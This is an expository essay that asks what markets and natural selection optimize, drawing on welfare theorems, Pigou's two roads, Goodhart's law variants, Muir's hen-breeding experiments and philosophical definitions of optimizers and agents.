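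If Ann also spends 4% of her wealth each round while Ben spends 1%, she has about a third as much as he does after the same 100 tosses, and she falls further behind as they go on. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a general result of this kind for complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. Under its assumptions, a person's long-run survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Among equally patient people, the market favours those who learn the truth.

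Real markets are incomplete, so they can fail to select for accurate investors. If some investors are too optimistic about an asset, they bid up its price. An accurate investor sees that it is now a poor investment and rationally decides to spend more today and save less. By saving less, she can gradually lose her share of the market's wealth to the optimists. Even in complete markets, selection for accurate investors may make prices less accurate. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* notes that a price reflecting many people's opinions can be more accurate than any one of them, because opposite mistakes cancel out. A market that leaves all the money with the single most accurate person loses this advantage.

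Profit is therefore still a good short name for what a market selects for, if it means keeping and growing one's capital in competition with other traders. Efficiency and good judgement often help, and so do thrift and a large cash reserve.

### What prices maximize

A much more impressive theorem supports allocation by prices. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices, along with everyone's purchases and sales, in which each person buys what they like best of what they can afford, each firm chooses its most profitable plan, and supply equals demand for every good. According to the first welfare theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible arrangement would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

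The theorem requires everybody to take prices as given, which rules out monopolists. Everything people care about must have a price, including future goods and insurance against risks, so there can be no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction). And people must always benefit from having a little more of everything.

The proof under these conditions starts with the case where people only trade goods that already exist. Suppose another way of dividing the goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than she could afford, or she would have bought it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they have, because if it cost less, they could have afforded something they liked even better. So the new bundles together cost more than everybody's combined wealth. But they consist of the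 same goods as before, which are worth exactly that total, so there cannot be such a division. With production, the proof also uses the fact that firms have already chosen the plans worth most at those prices.

Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. An arrangement in which one person owns and enjoys everything is efficient. The standard also doesn't rank most arrangements against one another, so it isn't yet something a market could maximize.

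The Japanese economist Takashi Negishi supplied a maximand in 1960. Suppose also that extra goods never add more to a person's satisfaction than earlier ones did. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for people's utilities, the numbers that measure how satisfied they are. Then for every competitive equilibrium there are weights a₁, a₂ and so on such that the equilibrium maximizes the following sum over all feasible arrangements:

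W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

Each person's weight is one divided by the satisfaction they would get from one more unit of money. Since an extra pound usually means less to the rich than to the poor, the rich usually get larger weights.

Suppose two people have wealth of £99 and £1 and the same logarithmic preferences, so each gets ln d units of satisfaction from d doses of a medicine. They both spend the same fraction of their wealth on it, and an extra pound is worth 1/99 of a unit to the first person and 1 unit to the second. Their weights are therefore 99 and 1. If there are 100 doses, the market maximizes 99 ln d₁ + ln d₂, giving the first person 99 doses and the second person 1.

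We can check this by moving one dose from the richer person to the poorer. The poorer person goes from one dose to two and gains ln 2, or about 0.69. The richer person goes from 99 doses to 98 and loses about 0.01. The plain sum of their satisfaction rises by about 0.68, and it would be highest at 50 doses each. But the weighted sum falls, because the richer person's loss is multiplied by 99, which makes it about 1, more than the poorer person's gain. The market therefore leaves the dose with the richer person.

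These weights follow from who owns what, not from a judgement of how much each person matters, so a different division of wealth would give different weights. Calculating them also requires knowing the equilibrium first. Negishi's sum therefore describes a point where a market can settle, but like Grafen's links between selection and optimization, it doesn't establish that the process moves towards that point.

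### Why a market need not behave like a person

Many economists model all the consumers in a country as a single person with consistent preferences, the "representative individual". Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this habit deserved "a decent burial". His main evidence was a set of results from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu.

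The results concern excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. A textbook consumer's excess demand changes smoothly with prices, balances her budget, and depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price doesn't change it. These properties survive when we add up many consumers, but Debreu showed that in general no others do. For any pattern of excess demand with these properties, there is a group of perfectly rational consumers who together would produce it, except perhaps at prices very close to zero.

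A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. For example, suppose a baker has 35 loaves and a fisher has 35 fish, and each stands for many people like them. The baker always eats three loaves with one fish, and the fisher always eats three fish with one loaf.

| Prices | Baker wants | Fisher wants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf £1, fish £2 | 21 loaves, 7 fish | 10 loaves, 30 fish | 31 loaves, 37 fish |
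| Loaf £2, fish £1 | 30 loaves, 10 fish | 7 loaves, 21 fish | 37 loaves, 31 fish |

At either set of prices, the pair have £105 to spend between them. When loaves cost £1, they choose the upper basket, though they could buy the lower one for £99. When loaves cost £2, they choose the lower basket, though the upper one would then cost £99. A single person who chose this way would be inconsistent. The baker and the fisher are each consistent, but their combined choice reverses because a higher bread price makes the baker richer, and the baker is the one who likes bread.

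Their market may also fail to settle. If loaves and fish cost the same, the pair want exactly 35 of each, so this is an equilibrium. But if loaves become slightly cheaper, the baker gets poorer and the pair want fewer than 35 loaves. Some bread goes unsold, which pushes its price down further. The equilibrium maximizes a Negishi sum, but ordinary price changes lead away from it. These changes also alter the value of the baker's and the fisher's wealth, so the market can't be maximizing a sum with the same fixed weights throughout.

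In special cases, a group does behave like one person. Kirman gives the example of people who share the same preferences and, as they get richer, buy more of everything in the same proportions. The two people who wanted medicine were like this. Kirman thought few economists would find such assumptions plausible. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, reach a similarly discouraging conclusion for a representative whose preferences have the same structure as those of the people she represents.

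Even a representative whose choices always match the group's may have the wrong preferences. Kirman cites a numerical example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers the first of two situations, while everyone in the group prefers the second. A government that followed the representative's preferences could therefore make everyone in the group worse off. Kirman's argument shows that one cannot infer a market's goal from the rationality of the people in it, though some markets may still maximize something.

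### The two roads

Externalities violate one of the conditions of the welfare theorem. The English economist Arthur Pigou illustrated this with two roads in 1920. In the modern version, everybody drives from one town to another. The first road always takes 1 hour. The second is narrow and takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do.

A driver on the wide road can save time by switching to the narrow one unless everybody else is on it. So all the drivers end up on the narrow road, and the trip takes everyone an hour. If they split evenly, half would take an hour and the other half 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes, and nobody would be worse off. But an even split is not an equilibrium, because drivers on the wide road would switch.

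The average time is x² + 1 − x, since a share x takes x hours and a share 1 − x takes 1 hour. It is lowest when x is one half. But the drivers' own choices minimize something else:

x²/2 + 1 − x

To see where this comes from, imagine that the drivers join the roads one at a time, and count only how long each driver's road takes at the moment they join it. On the narrow road, these times rise steadily from 0 to x and add up to x²/2. The wide road adds 1 − x. The total leaves out the delay that each new driver causes to those already on the narrow road, which drivers also ignore when they choose a road.

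| Share on the narrow road | Average time | What the drivers' choices minimize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | 1 |
| ½ | 45 minutes | 0.625 |
| ¾ | about 49 minutes | 0.531 |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 0.5 |

As traffic moves from an even split to the narrow road, the quantity in the last column keeps falling while the average trip gets longer. Nobody wants that quantity minimized, and no driver or planner needs to have heard of it. This differs from cases of Goodhart's law, in which somebody chose a bad proxy.

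A toll can close the gap. At an even split, one more driver on the narrow road delays the others by half an hour in total. If the toll there is worth half an hour to drivers, the travel time and toll together are equivalent to x + ½ hours. This equals the 1 hour of the wide road when x is one half, so nobody has a reason to switch. If the toll instead rose with traffic and were always worth x hours, the drivers' choices would minimize the average time exactly. Real congestion charges use the same idea.

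The toll alone doesn't make any driver better off, though. Those on the narrow road save half an hour and pay what that time is worth to them, and those on the wide road still take an hour. But half the drivers pay the equivalent of 30 minutes, so if the authorities share the revenue equally among all drivers, each gains the equivalent of 15 minutes.

Without a toll, the traffic fits the definition of an optimizer better than the market for bread and fish does. Whenever drivers switch to the faster road, x²/2 + 1 − x falls, until everyone is on the narrow road. An observer could use the formula to predict where the traffic will end up, provided that drivers know how long each road takes and care only about their own time. The drivers just want to get to the next town. Similarly, the two people in the medicine market want medicine and have no interest in a sum that weights one of them 99 times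 as heavily as the other.

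## Goodhart's law in selection processes: whose target is missed

Goodhart's law involves a measure that somebody chose as a stand-in for something else, unlike the problem of the two roads. Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once somebody puts pressure on them "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" corresponds to the number of loaves, which the town council subsidizes as a stand-in for its actual goal, affordable bread.

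Both versions assume that someone is applying the pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds this assumption into its definition of a Goodhart effect, which occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal the optimizer intends. Natural selection and markets intend nothing, so a strict reading excludes both. But some of the mechanisms the paper describes need only a number and a process that keeps whatever scores high on it. The cause of a gap between proxy and target is therefore a separate question from what makes the gap a failure.

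### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure used for selection. Suppose a farmer wants hens with a good inherited capacity to lay, and picks the ones with the best records last year. A record depends on capacity and on luck, such as a place near the feeder, so the top hens are on average both better and luckier than the rest. Their daughters inherit the capacity but not the luck, so on average they lay fewer eggs than their mothers' records would suggest.

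Extremal Goodhart comes from pushing a measure beyond its observed range. In an ordinary flock, heavier chickens may well be healthier. But if a farmer breeds only from the heaviest for thirty generations, she may end up with birds whose legs can't carry them, even though the link between weight and health was real in the original flock.

In causal Goodhart, the person who uses the measure intervenes and breaks its connection to the target. For example, a bakery owner notices that shops with good bread have long queues, so he closes one of his two tills. The queue gets longer, but the bread doesn't improve. Manheim and Garrabrant give the subtler example of someone who chooses a site for windmills by its wind speed, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

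Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke. Some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key, according to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law. The causal kind needs someone to intervene, and the adversarial kind needs an agent who responds to the measure. But blind variation can do much the same damage as the typists did. Females of many bird and fish species prefer redder males, and biologists often regard the red pigments, carotenoids, as a sign of good condition. John and colleagues describe some male fish that have evolved substitute pigments, which may take fewer resources to make, and some male birds whose feather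 structures make their colours look richer with no extra pigment. A mutation that produced the colour another way could spread, without any planning, because females couldn't always tell the difference.

### What a high score is worth

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Write G for a variant's true value by the target, ξ for the error, and M for the measure:

M = G + ξ

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Count each from its average, so that an ordinary variant scores zero, and write σ²(G) and σ²(ξ) for their variances. Among variants that score m, the average true value is then:

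E(G | M = m) = m · σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(ξ))

A variant's score is the sum of its target value and an error. If the two have equal variances, each contributes half of the score on average, so variants that score 4 have an average target value of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the target, that average is only 1.

Animal breeders call this fraction heritability when the target is the genetic merit that an animal passes on and the error is everything else that affects its record. They expect the offspring of selected parents to keep only that fraction of their parents' lead over the flock.

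*Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Here that means marking down high scores in advance. If all the records are equally noisy, though, the correction doesn't change the hens' ranking, so the farmer buys the same birds but with more realistic expectations.

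Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the average true value of the variants that pass keeps rising as the selector raises the threshold, even though the measure becomes less informative among them. With equal variances, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.71 in the whole population and only about 0.3 among the top 1%, but the average true value of that top 1% is 1.9 standard deviations above the population's. A manager who looked only at the people she had hired could easily conclude that her entrance test was worthless, even though it had helped her hire better people.

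Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the target. If the error tends to be low when the true value is high, as when a farm undercounts the eggs of its best layers, the true values of top scorers fall less far below their scores and can even exceed them.

### When the top scorers are worse

Huge errors are so rare in a normal distribution that they are almost negligible, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they are uncommon yet still matter, and they can largely determine which items rank highest.

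Suppose a bank has 1,000 traders. Half are good and make it £1 million a year, while the other half make nothing. Ten traders, good or bad, also happen to get windfalls of between £10 million and £100 million. If the bank keeps the 500 traders with the highest profits, about 495 of them will be good. If it keeps only the top ten, they will be the ten with windfalls, and only about five will be good, the same as if the bank had picked ten traders at random.

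El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general result of this kind. They take a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 and add an independent error that follows a heavy-tailed power law. As the selector raises the cutoff score, the average true value of those selected first increases, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection. The very top scorers are therefore worse, on average, than the moderately high scorers.

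As a rough guide for such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that even if measure and target have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed error. In one of their examples, where the target also has a power-law tail, being more selective becomes counterproductive only when the selector picks about one candidate in four million. If the target's tail is heavier than the error's, the highest scorers are usually the best.

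Selection can have worse results when the error depends on the target. Suppose the bank's 500 bad traders make wild bets that break even on average, while its good traders avoid such bets. Ten of the bad traders win tens of millions each, and the other 490 lose about a million each. The bank's ten most profitable traders are then all bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse variants have heavier-tailed errors, and the average true value of the selected variants falls without limit as the selection threshold rises. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so an audit for bias alone would not detect the problem.

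How far a measure can be trusted also depends on how its errors are related to the target, not just on how large they can get. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, large errors go with low true values, and the true value of the top scorers falls faster if the error's tail is *lighter*.

None of the traders needs to be trying to fool the bank, or even to know that it ranks them.

### What the measure leaves out

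A measure can be perfectly accurate and still mislead because it covers only part of the target. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a model of this by the AI researchers Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In Neth's example, someone values happiness x and beauty y equally but can measure only happiness. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources impose the condition:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

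The best achievable mixture has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6.64. If the person maximizes happiness alone, they get about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. That lowers the total from 6 for someone who started with 3 units of each, but slightly raises it from 4 for someone who started with 2 units of each.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when all good things use up the same limited resources, maximizing the proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth accepts the proof but points out that it doesn't show the person using the proxy ends up worse off. That depends on where they start and how low the omitted things can go. A hen's food is one such limited resource, because whatever she puts into eggshells isn't available for her bones. A breeder who counts only eggs may therefore get hens with brittle bones, even if the count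 is accurate.

### Choosing hens and choosing cages

A count of each hen's eggs can also leave out what she does to other hens. Suppose a farmer keeps hens in cages of four, and a gentle hen in a peaceful cage lays 250 eggs a year. A bully gets more of the food and lays 20 extra, but she makes every other hen in the cage lay 60 fewer.

| Bullies in the cage | Eggs per bully | Eggs per gentle hen | Eggs from the whole cage |
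|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 270 | 190 | 840 |
| 2 | 210 | 130 | 680 |
| 3 | 150 | 70 | 520 |
| 4 | 90 | – | 360 |

In every mixed cage, the bullies lay 80 more eggs than their gentle cage-mates, and the best layer on the farm is a bully with three gentle companions. If the farmer breeds from the best individuals, bullies will spread until each hen lays only 90 eggs. If she breeds from the best cages, she will choose gentle hens. The harm a bully does to her cage-mates is an externality, and counting eggs by the cage takes it into account.

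In 1982 the American poultry geneticist William Muir began an experiment with White Leghorn hens that used this idea. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* describes how he housed the daughters of each rooster in a shared cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. Sisters tend to have similar temperaments, so the hens in a violent family harmed one another. The share of hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Annual egg production per hen rose from 91 to 237 eggs, and their total weight from 5.1 kg to 13.4 kg, though individual eggs got no heavier. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. He suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such hens, a common way to limit injuries from pecking.

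Muir compared hens bred from the best cages with an unselected line that lived one hen to a cage. By the sixth generation, the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as the unselected hens did alone, so most of the danger of sharing a cage was gone. This is an impressive result, but the experiment can't show what breeding from the best individual hens would have done over the same period, although writers sometimes describe it as a contest between the two methods. It also can't show how much of the improvement came from changes in care or housing.

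Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages: behavioral responses*, used a better design for comparing the types of hen, keeping selected hens, unselected hens and a commercial strain in both single cages and cages of twelve. But a commercial strain differs from an experimental line in many ways besides how its breeders chose the parents, so the case against choosing the best individuals rests partly on reasoning like that behind the table.

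Goodhart divergence can occur in a henhouse even though the hens don't know about the egg count and aren't trying to raise it. This is because the farmer has a target, a productive flock, and uses each hen's egg record as a sign of it. If she had wanted birds for cockfighting, she would have chosen the same bullies from the same records and got the birds she wanted.

### Regulators that may have no goal

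John and colleagues want a single account that covers farmers, governments, brains and animals. Their opening example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, fearing plague, paid a bounty for dead rats. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead. Soon people saw tailless rats running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

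The account has four parts. A regulator is anything with an apparent goal that rewards or selects others, such as the colonial government. The goal is the state it seeks, here fewer rats, and the proxy is the property it rewards, here tails. The "agents" are whatever it rewards or selects. Unlike ordinary agents, they need not represent anything or have goals, so they could be unborn animals or patterns of activity in a brain.

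According to John and colleagues, pressure towards what they call proxy failure arises when a proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. A female Virginia opossum, for example, can have more young than teats, and in one litter 18 newborns competed for 13 teats. If speed to a teat is a proxy for general vigour, a weak newborn can beat a healthier one by putting its growth into strong forelegs. In *Proxyeconomics* (2022), Oliver Braganza, one of John's co-authors, argues that any proxy becomes a target for the people who compete on it. He also explains why a perfect proxy is rarely available. A journal would ideally publish only results that other scientists will be able to replicate, but it has to decide before anyone has tried to replicate them.

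Pressure doesn't always lead to failure, because the regulators may themselves be subject to selection. If a sales department rewards its staff for the number of phone calls they make, they may hang up too soon to sell anything. If the firm loses enough money, its managers will change the rule or it will go bankrupt. Competition thus limits how far a firm's internal measures can drift from profit, but not how far profit can drift from what the town wants.

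The scheme works well for Hanoi, but it is doubtful when the regulator is a market. John and colleagues list prosperity and wellbeing as the market's goal and profit as its proxy, although they admit that goals are hard to define in such systems. Firms survive by keeping and growing their capital, and nothing in that process measures wellbeing. Prosperity is a goal that people have, and they may support markets because they expect profit to track it. In that case, profit is a proxy for what people want, but the market uses it only as a selection criterion.

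### Does the peahen make a mistake?

The peahen's case is harder to classify than the French official's. She chooses a mate partly by his tail, which a biologist may treat as a proxy for the health of her future chicks. One well-known theory holds that the proxy is reliable because only a strong male can carry such a burden. Suppose, however, that the tail has become so heavy that it no longer indicates health and makes her sons more likely to die young.

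Ronald Fisher saw how females could keep preferring long tails even though they reduce survival. A peahen who chooses a short-tailed male will have short-tailed sons, who attract fewer mates. Suppose 90% of short-tailed sons survive and father 4 chicks each, while only 60% of long-tailed sons survive but father 10 each. She can expect 3.6 grandchildren from each short-tailed son and 6 from each long-tailed one. Biologists call this process runaway selection because the preference and the tail can drive each other to extremes.

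John and colleagues say that biologists who expect signals to indicate fitness reliably must see runaway tails as proxy failure. But the tail has failed only as a sign of survival, and it is still an excellent sign of how many grandchildren a peahen will have. If what she wants is a magnificent tail, as Darwin's view of sexual selection allows, she gets that too. Whether the proxy has failed therefore depends on which goal we attribute to her, and her behaviour alone may not settle which is right.

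John and colleagues defend such attributions as teleonomic reasoning, in which a biologist describes an organism as if it had a goal because this explains its behavior efficiently. That is a good reason to use the description for predictions, but a weaker basis for saying that the organism has failed. If a peahen's choices depart from the goal a biologist has assigned to her, the biologist may have assigned the wrong goal.

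Dropping goals altogether would avoid this problem, but then nothing would count as a failure. An engineer can describe a thermostat with a candle under it in purely physical terms: the sensor is at 21 degrees, the heating is off, and the far end of the room is at 14 degrees. This is a failure only if somebody wanted the room to be warm.

Evolutionary history may set a standard for a part of the body even if nobody holds that standard, but a part's failure to meet it doesn't show that natural selection has missed a target. Our receptors for sweetness evolved because they helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, so perhaps they malfunction when they respond to the sweetener aspartame, which provides almost no energy in the amounts people use. John and colleagues discuss this example and note that people choose aspartame because it gives them sweetness without the calories. Even if the receptors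 are failing to perform their historical function, other receptors would still become more common if people with these ones left fewer descendants.

### Where there is a target to miss

The farmer's target is separate from the measure she selects on, so she can be wrong about her hens even when every egg count is right. A peahen may also have a separate target, or she may just like long tails. In the wild, variants that leave more descendants become more common, and their reproduction isn't a proxy for any further goal of natural selection. If bullying spreads through a wild flock and fewer chicks survive each year, no proxy has failed, though the flock has changed for the worse by the birds' own standards or ours.

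Goodhart's law therefore applies only if someone has a target distinct from the selection criterion and someone relies on the criterion as a sign of that target. A doctor wants her patient to recover and dislikes antibiotic resistance, but she never used the bacteria's growth rate to measure his health, so resistance is not a case of Goodhart's law. A government that sells its bus company because it expects profitable routes to be useful ones has made profit a proxy for usefulness, and that proxy can fail in the way Goodhart described. A town that never relied on profit as a proxy can still object to a bakery's smoke, but Goodhart's law does not describe its objection.

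Still, once someone has specified the target, whether selection has diverged from it in a particular case is a matter of fact. The farmer can count the eggs from each cage, and her neighbours can check her count.

Goodhart divergence is also separate from an agent's misalignment, at least if we define misalignment by motive. Badly chosen hens have no goals that conflict with the farmer's plans for the flock. Conversely, a farm manager who plans to steal the egg money is misaligned with the farmer even if the farmer has never measured his work and he never gets a chance to steal. The typists at Lincoln Electric showed both problems, since they wanted money more than finished letters and the pay scheme rewarded keystrokes.

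| Requirement | Goodhart divergence | An agent's misalignment, by motive |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody whose target or aims provide the standard | Yes | Yes |
| A proxy that somebody relies on as a sign of the target | Yes | No |
| Selection or reward that acts on the proxy | Yes | No |
| Goals in the thing under judgement | No | Yes |
| A gap that shows up in results | Yes | No |

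## When an optimizer counts as an agent

Anyone who defines misalignment by motive needs a way to tell which optimizers are agents. Such a definition fits a typist who taps one key all through lunch to get paid for the keystrokes. It doesn't fit a bacterial colony that becomes resistant to an antibiotic, because the colony isn't trying to do anything, although it moves just as reliably towards a result that somebody dislikes. Natural selection and markets are hard to classify, partly because writers disagree about what an optimizer is.

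### Three definitions of an optimizer

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from a broad range of starting points and despite disturbances. The definition doesn't require a separate engine or mind that does the optimizing. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls back to the bottom if somebody kicks it part of the way up.

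The philosopher Ernest Nagel held in 1977 that a goal-directed process can reach its end by different routes and corrects for disturbances, as the body does when it keeps the water content of blood at about 90%. He added a condition to exclude cases like a marble coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds that condition somewhat obscure. Okasha also thinks behaviour alone rarely settles what a process is directed at. A salmon can head for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, so its goal can't simply be the state in which it reliably ends up.

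Some populations and markets meet Flint's definition, and others don't. A colony under a steady dose of antibiotic meets it, because resistance returns even if an accident kills most of the resistant cells. The three strains of bacteria that keep replacing one another don't, because they never settle. The drivers on Pigou's two roads meet the definition, but the market for bread and fish doesn't, because it drifts away from its equilibrium after a small disturbance.

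The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks the word "optimizer" is used for two different kinds of process, which he calls selection and control in *Selection vs Control*, though he has no precise definition of either. A selection process can try out a candidate, see how good it is, and go back for another, while a control process has to act in the one situation it is in. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates this with two ways of finding a target. A heat-seeking missile uses control, because it steers towards more heat as it flies. Someone with a device that could teleport them to any point and back would use selection, because they could visit many places and pick the right one.

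Natural selection is closer to Demski's selection than to control, since it tries many variants and keeps some. But its trials take place in the world and change it, so a species that dies out gets no second try. A market does some of each. Bankruptcy selects among bakeries, while the price of flour works more like a control system, because a shortage raises the price, which brings in more flour.

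*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses a much stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer. Under a strict reading, neither natural selection nor a market qualifies, because no part of a gene pool contains a score for comparing variants, and the drivers on the two roads have never seen the formula that their choices minimize.

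The strict definition doesn't pick out the agents. TechneMarke's chip-layout program satisfies it without being an agent. Conversely, *Selection vs Control* describes a guided missile that tracks its target and calculates a course from a formula. The missile would act on a picture of the world but fail the strict definition, because it wouldn't search for anything. Internal search and agency are therefore separate, and an optimizer of any kind must pass some further test to count as an agent.

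### Whether it helps to assume beliefs and desires

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to settle such cases by prediction, using what he called the intentional stance. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes his description of the method. We first assume that the thing is rational. We then work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it is for, and what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. For example, if a baker hears that flour is about to become expensive, anyone can predict that he will buy some now, but in practice nobody could predict this from the position of every molecule in his shop.

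One can also apply the intentional stance to things that clearly have no beliefs. Dennett's own example was a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay exactly where it is. The prediction comes true, but people already knew that lecterns stay put. The intentional stance therefore has to work better than predicting from physics or from what something was designed to do. A thermostat is a borderline case. "It wants the room at 21 degrees" is a quick way to predict when the heating will come on, but one can predict this just as well from a wiring diagram, along with what happens when a wire breaks. Dennett thought the preferences of a thermostat differ from those of an adult human only in complexity and sophistication.

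This makes agency seem to depend on who is predicting. A being with unlimited computing power could predict the baker from physics, so for that being he might not be an agent. Dennett replied that such a being would still miss a real pattern. The baker could order flour by phone, by letter or in person. These movements have almost nothing in common physically, but he would make any of them for the same reason.

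Dennett's reply is good, but it only helps if people can tell real patterns from imagined ones, and they are not very good at this. In a 1944 experiment, which Veit describes, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a box. Viewers readily attributed goals and intentions to the shapes. So the fact that people find it natural to say "nature abhors waste" or "the market is nervous" is very weak evidence that nature or the market is an agent.

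Natural selection does badly on the predictive test. Someone who thought that nature wanted its populations to flourish would expect it to keep out the gene D, which spreads even though it ends up killing most offspring. They could say instead that nature cares only about how many copies of each gene reach the next generation, but they would still have to do the same arithmetic to predict the outcome, so the "caring" would add nothing.

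It makes more sense to attribute beliefs to a market than desires. Saying "the market expects a bad harvest" can be useful, because traders who have heard about a drought bid up the price of wheat before anyone else notices. But no fixed set of preferences predicts the combined choices of the baker and the fisher, because those choices reversed when prices changed.

### Organisms as agents, and nature as an agent

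According to Wilson's review, Okasha accepts treating an evolved organism as an agent, which he calls type 1 agential thinking, but is skeptical of treating natural selection as one, which he calls type 2. Neither type involves claiming that the organism or natural selection has a mind.

Okasha's case for type 1 starts from a difference between functions and goals. A biologist can say what a meerkat's alarm call is for without considering the rest of the animal. But saying that the meerkat is trying to warn its companions attributes a goal to the whole animal, which makes sense only if its traits mostly serve the same end. He calls this unity of purpose. Organisms usually have it because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes, so describing one as an agent tells us something true about it that a list of functions would leave out.

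Describing an organism as an agent is misleading when its behaviors don't all serve the same goals. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which must happen for the fluke to complete its life cycle. The rest of the time, the ant forages much as other ants do. The ant gains nothing from the nightly climb, so a biologist couldn't explain the climb by its benefit to the ant.

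Wilson objects that people have many conflicting motives and still count as agents, so unity of purpose must come in degrees, and it is hard to say how much an agent needs. This seems right, but it weakens the condition less than he suggests, because a person who wants both to save money and to take a holiday is still fairly predictable.

According to Veit, Okasha objects to type 2 because he worries that the metaphor encourages people to think of evolution as directed towards ever higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. His objection is not that natural selection lacks beliefs and desires, since an ant may lack them too. Natural selection would also fail a test of unity badly, because it shaped the fluke's hold over ants but also favours any ant that can resist the fluke.

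In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, an essay on Okasha's book, Veit (2021) agrees that type 2 thinking probably does more harm than good, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. Veit is less comfortable than Okasha with type 1. His best example concerns *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that biologists grow in beakers of broth. Some cells make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Others join the mat without making glue, and when there are too many of them it falls apart. Biologists called these cells cheats and treated them as a problem that evolution had to solve. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested instead that the cheats could found new mats, because they can detach themselves. In a 2014 experiment, Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle made use of cheats became fitter than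 groups whose cheats were purged.

Veit thinks the word "cheat" made this idea hard to see. He admits that the mistake may have been to call these particular cells cheats, rather than to think in terms of agents. The case is evidence against using loaded names, but a biologist who asked in neutral terms what the detached cells achieved might not have been misled.

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks philosophers judge the agent concept by the wrong standard. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), he points out that every model includes features that the world lacks. Population biologists, for example, calculate with fractions of a rabbit. He judges an idea by whether it helps scientists make and test predictions. A trait can have an optimum only relative to some agent with some goal, and people are much better at solving logical problems that involve agents. He applies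 the concept to genes, organisms, and groups in which selection among the members is absent or negligible, such as groups of clones.

Gardner also argues that, according to Fisher's theorem, the agent is the individual organism and its goal is maximum fitness. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. Even if Gardner is right, his argument supports only type 1, because identifying the organism as the agent gives no reason to treat the process that shaped it as an agent too.

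Some biologists and philosophers make the stronger claim that an organism's agency explains things that neither its mechanisms nor natural selection can. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2024) argues that this claim is theoretically unsound and that current biology doesn't support it. This criticism doesn't apply to Gardner's position, because he uses agents to generate predictions and doesn't treat them as an additional cause.

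### What a corporation has that a market lacks

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit judge whether a system is an agent by how it is organized. They require an agent to have representations of how things are, motivations that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot on a table with some cylinders. Its cameras register whether each cylinder is upright, and when one falls over, the robot rolls to it and stands it up again.

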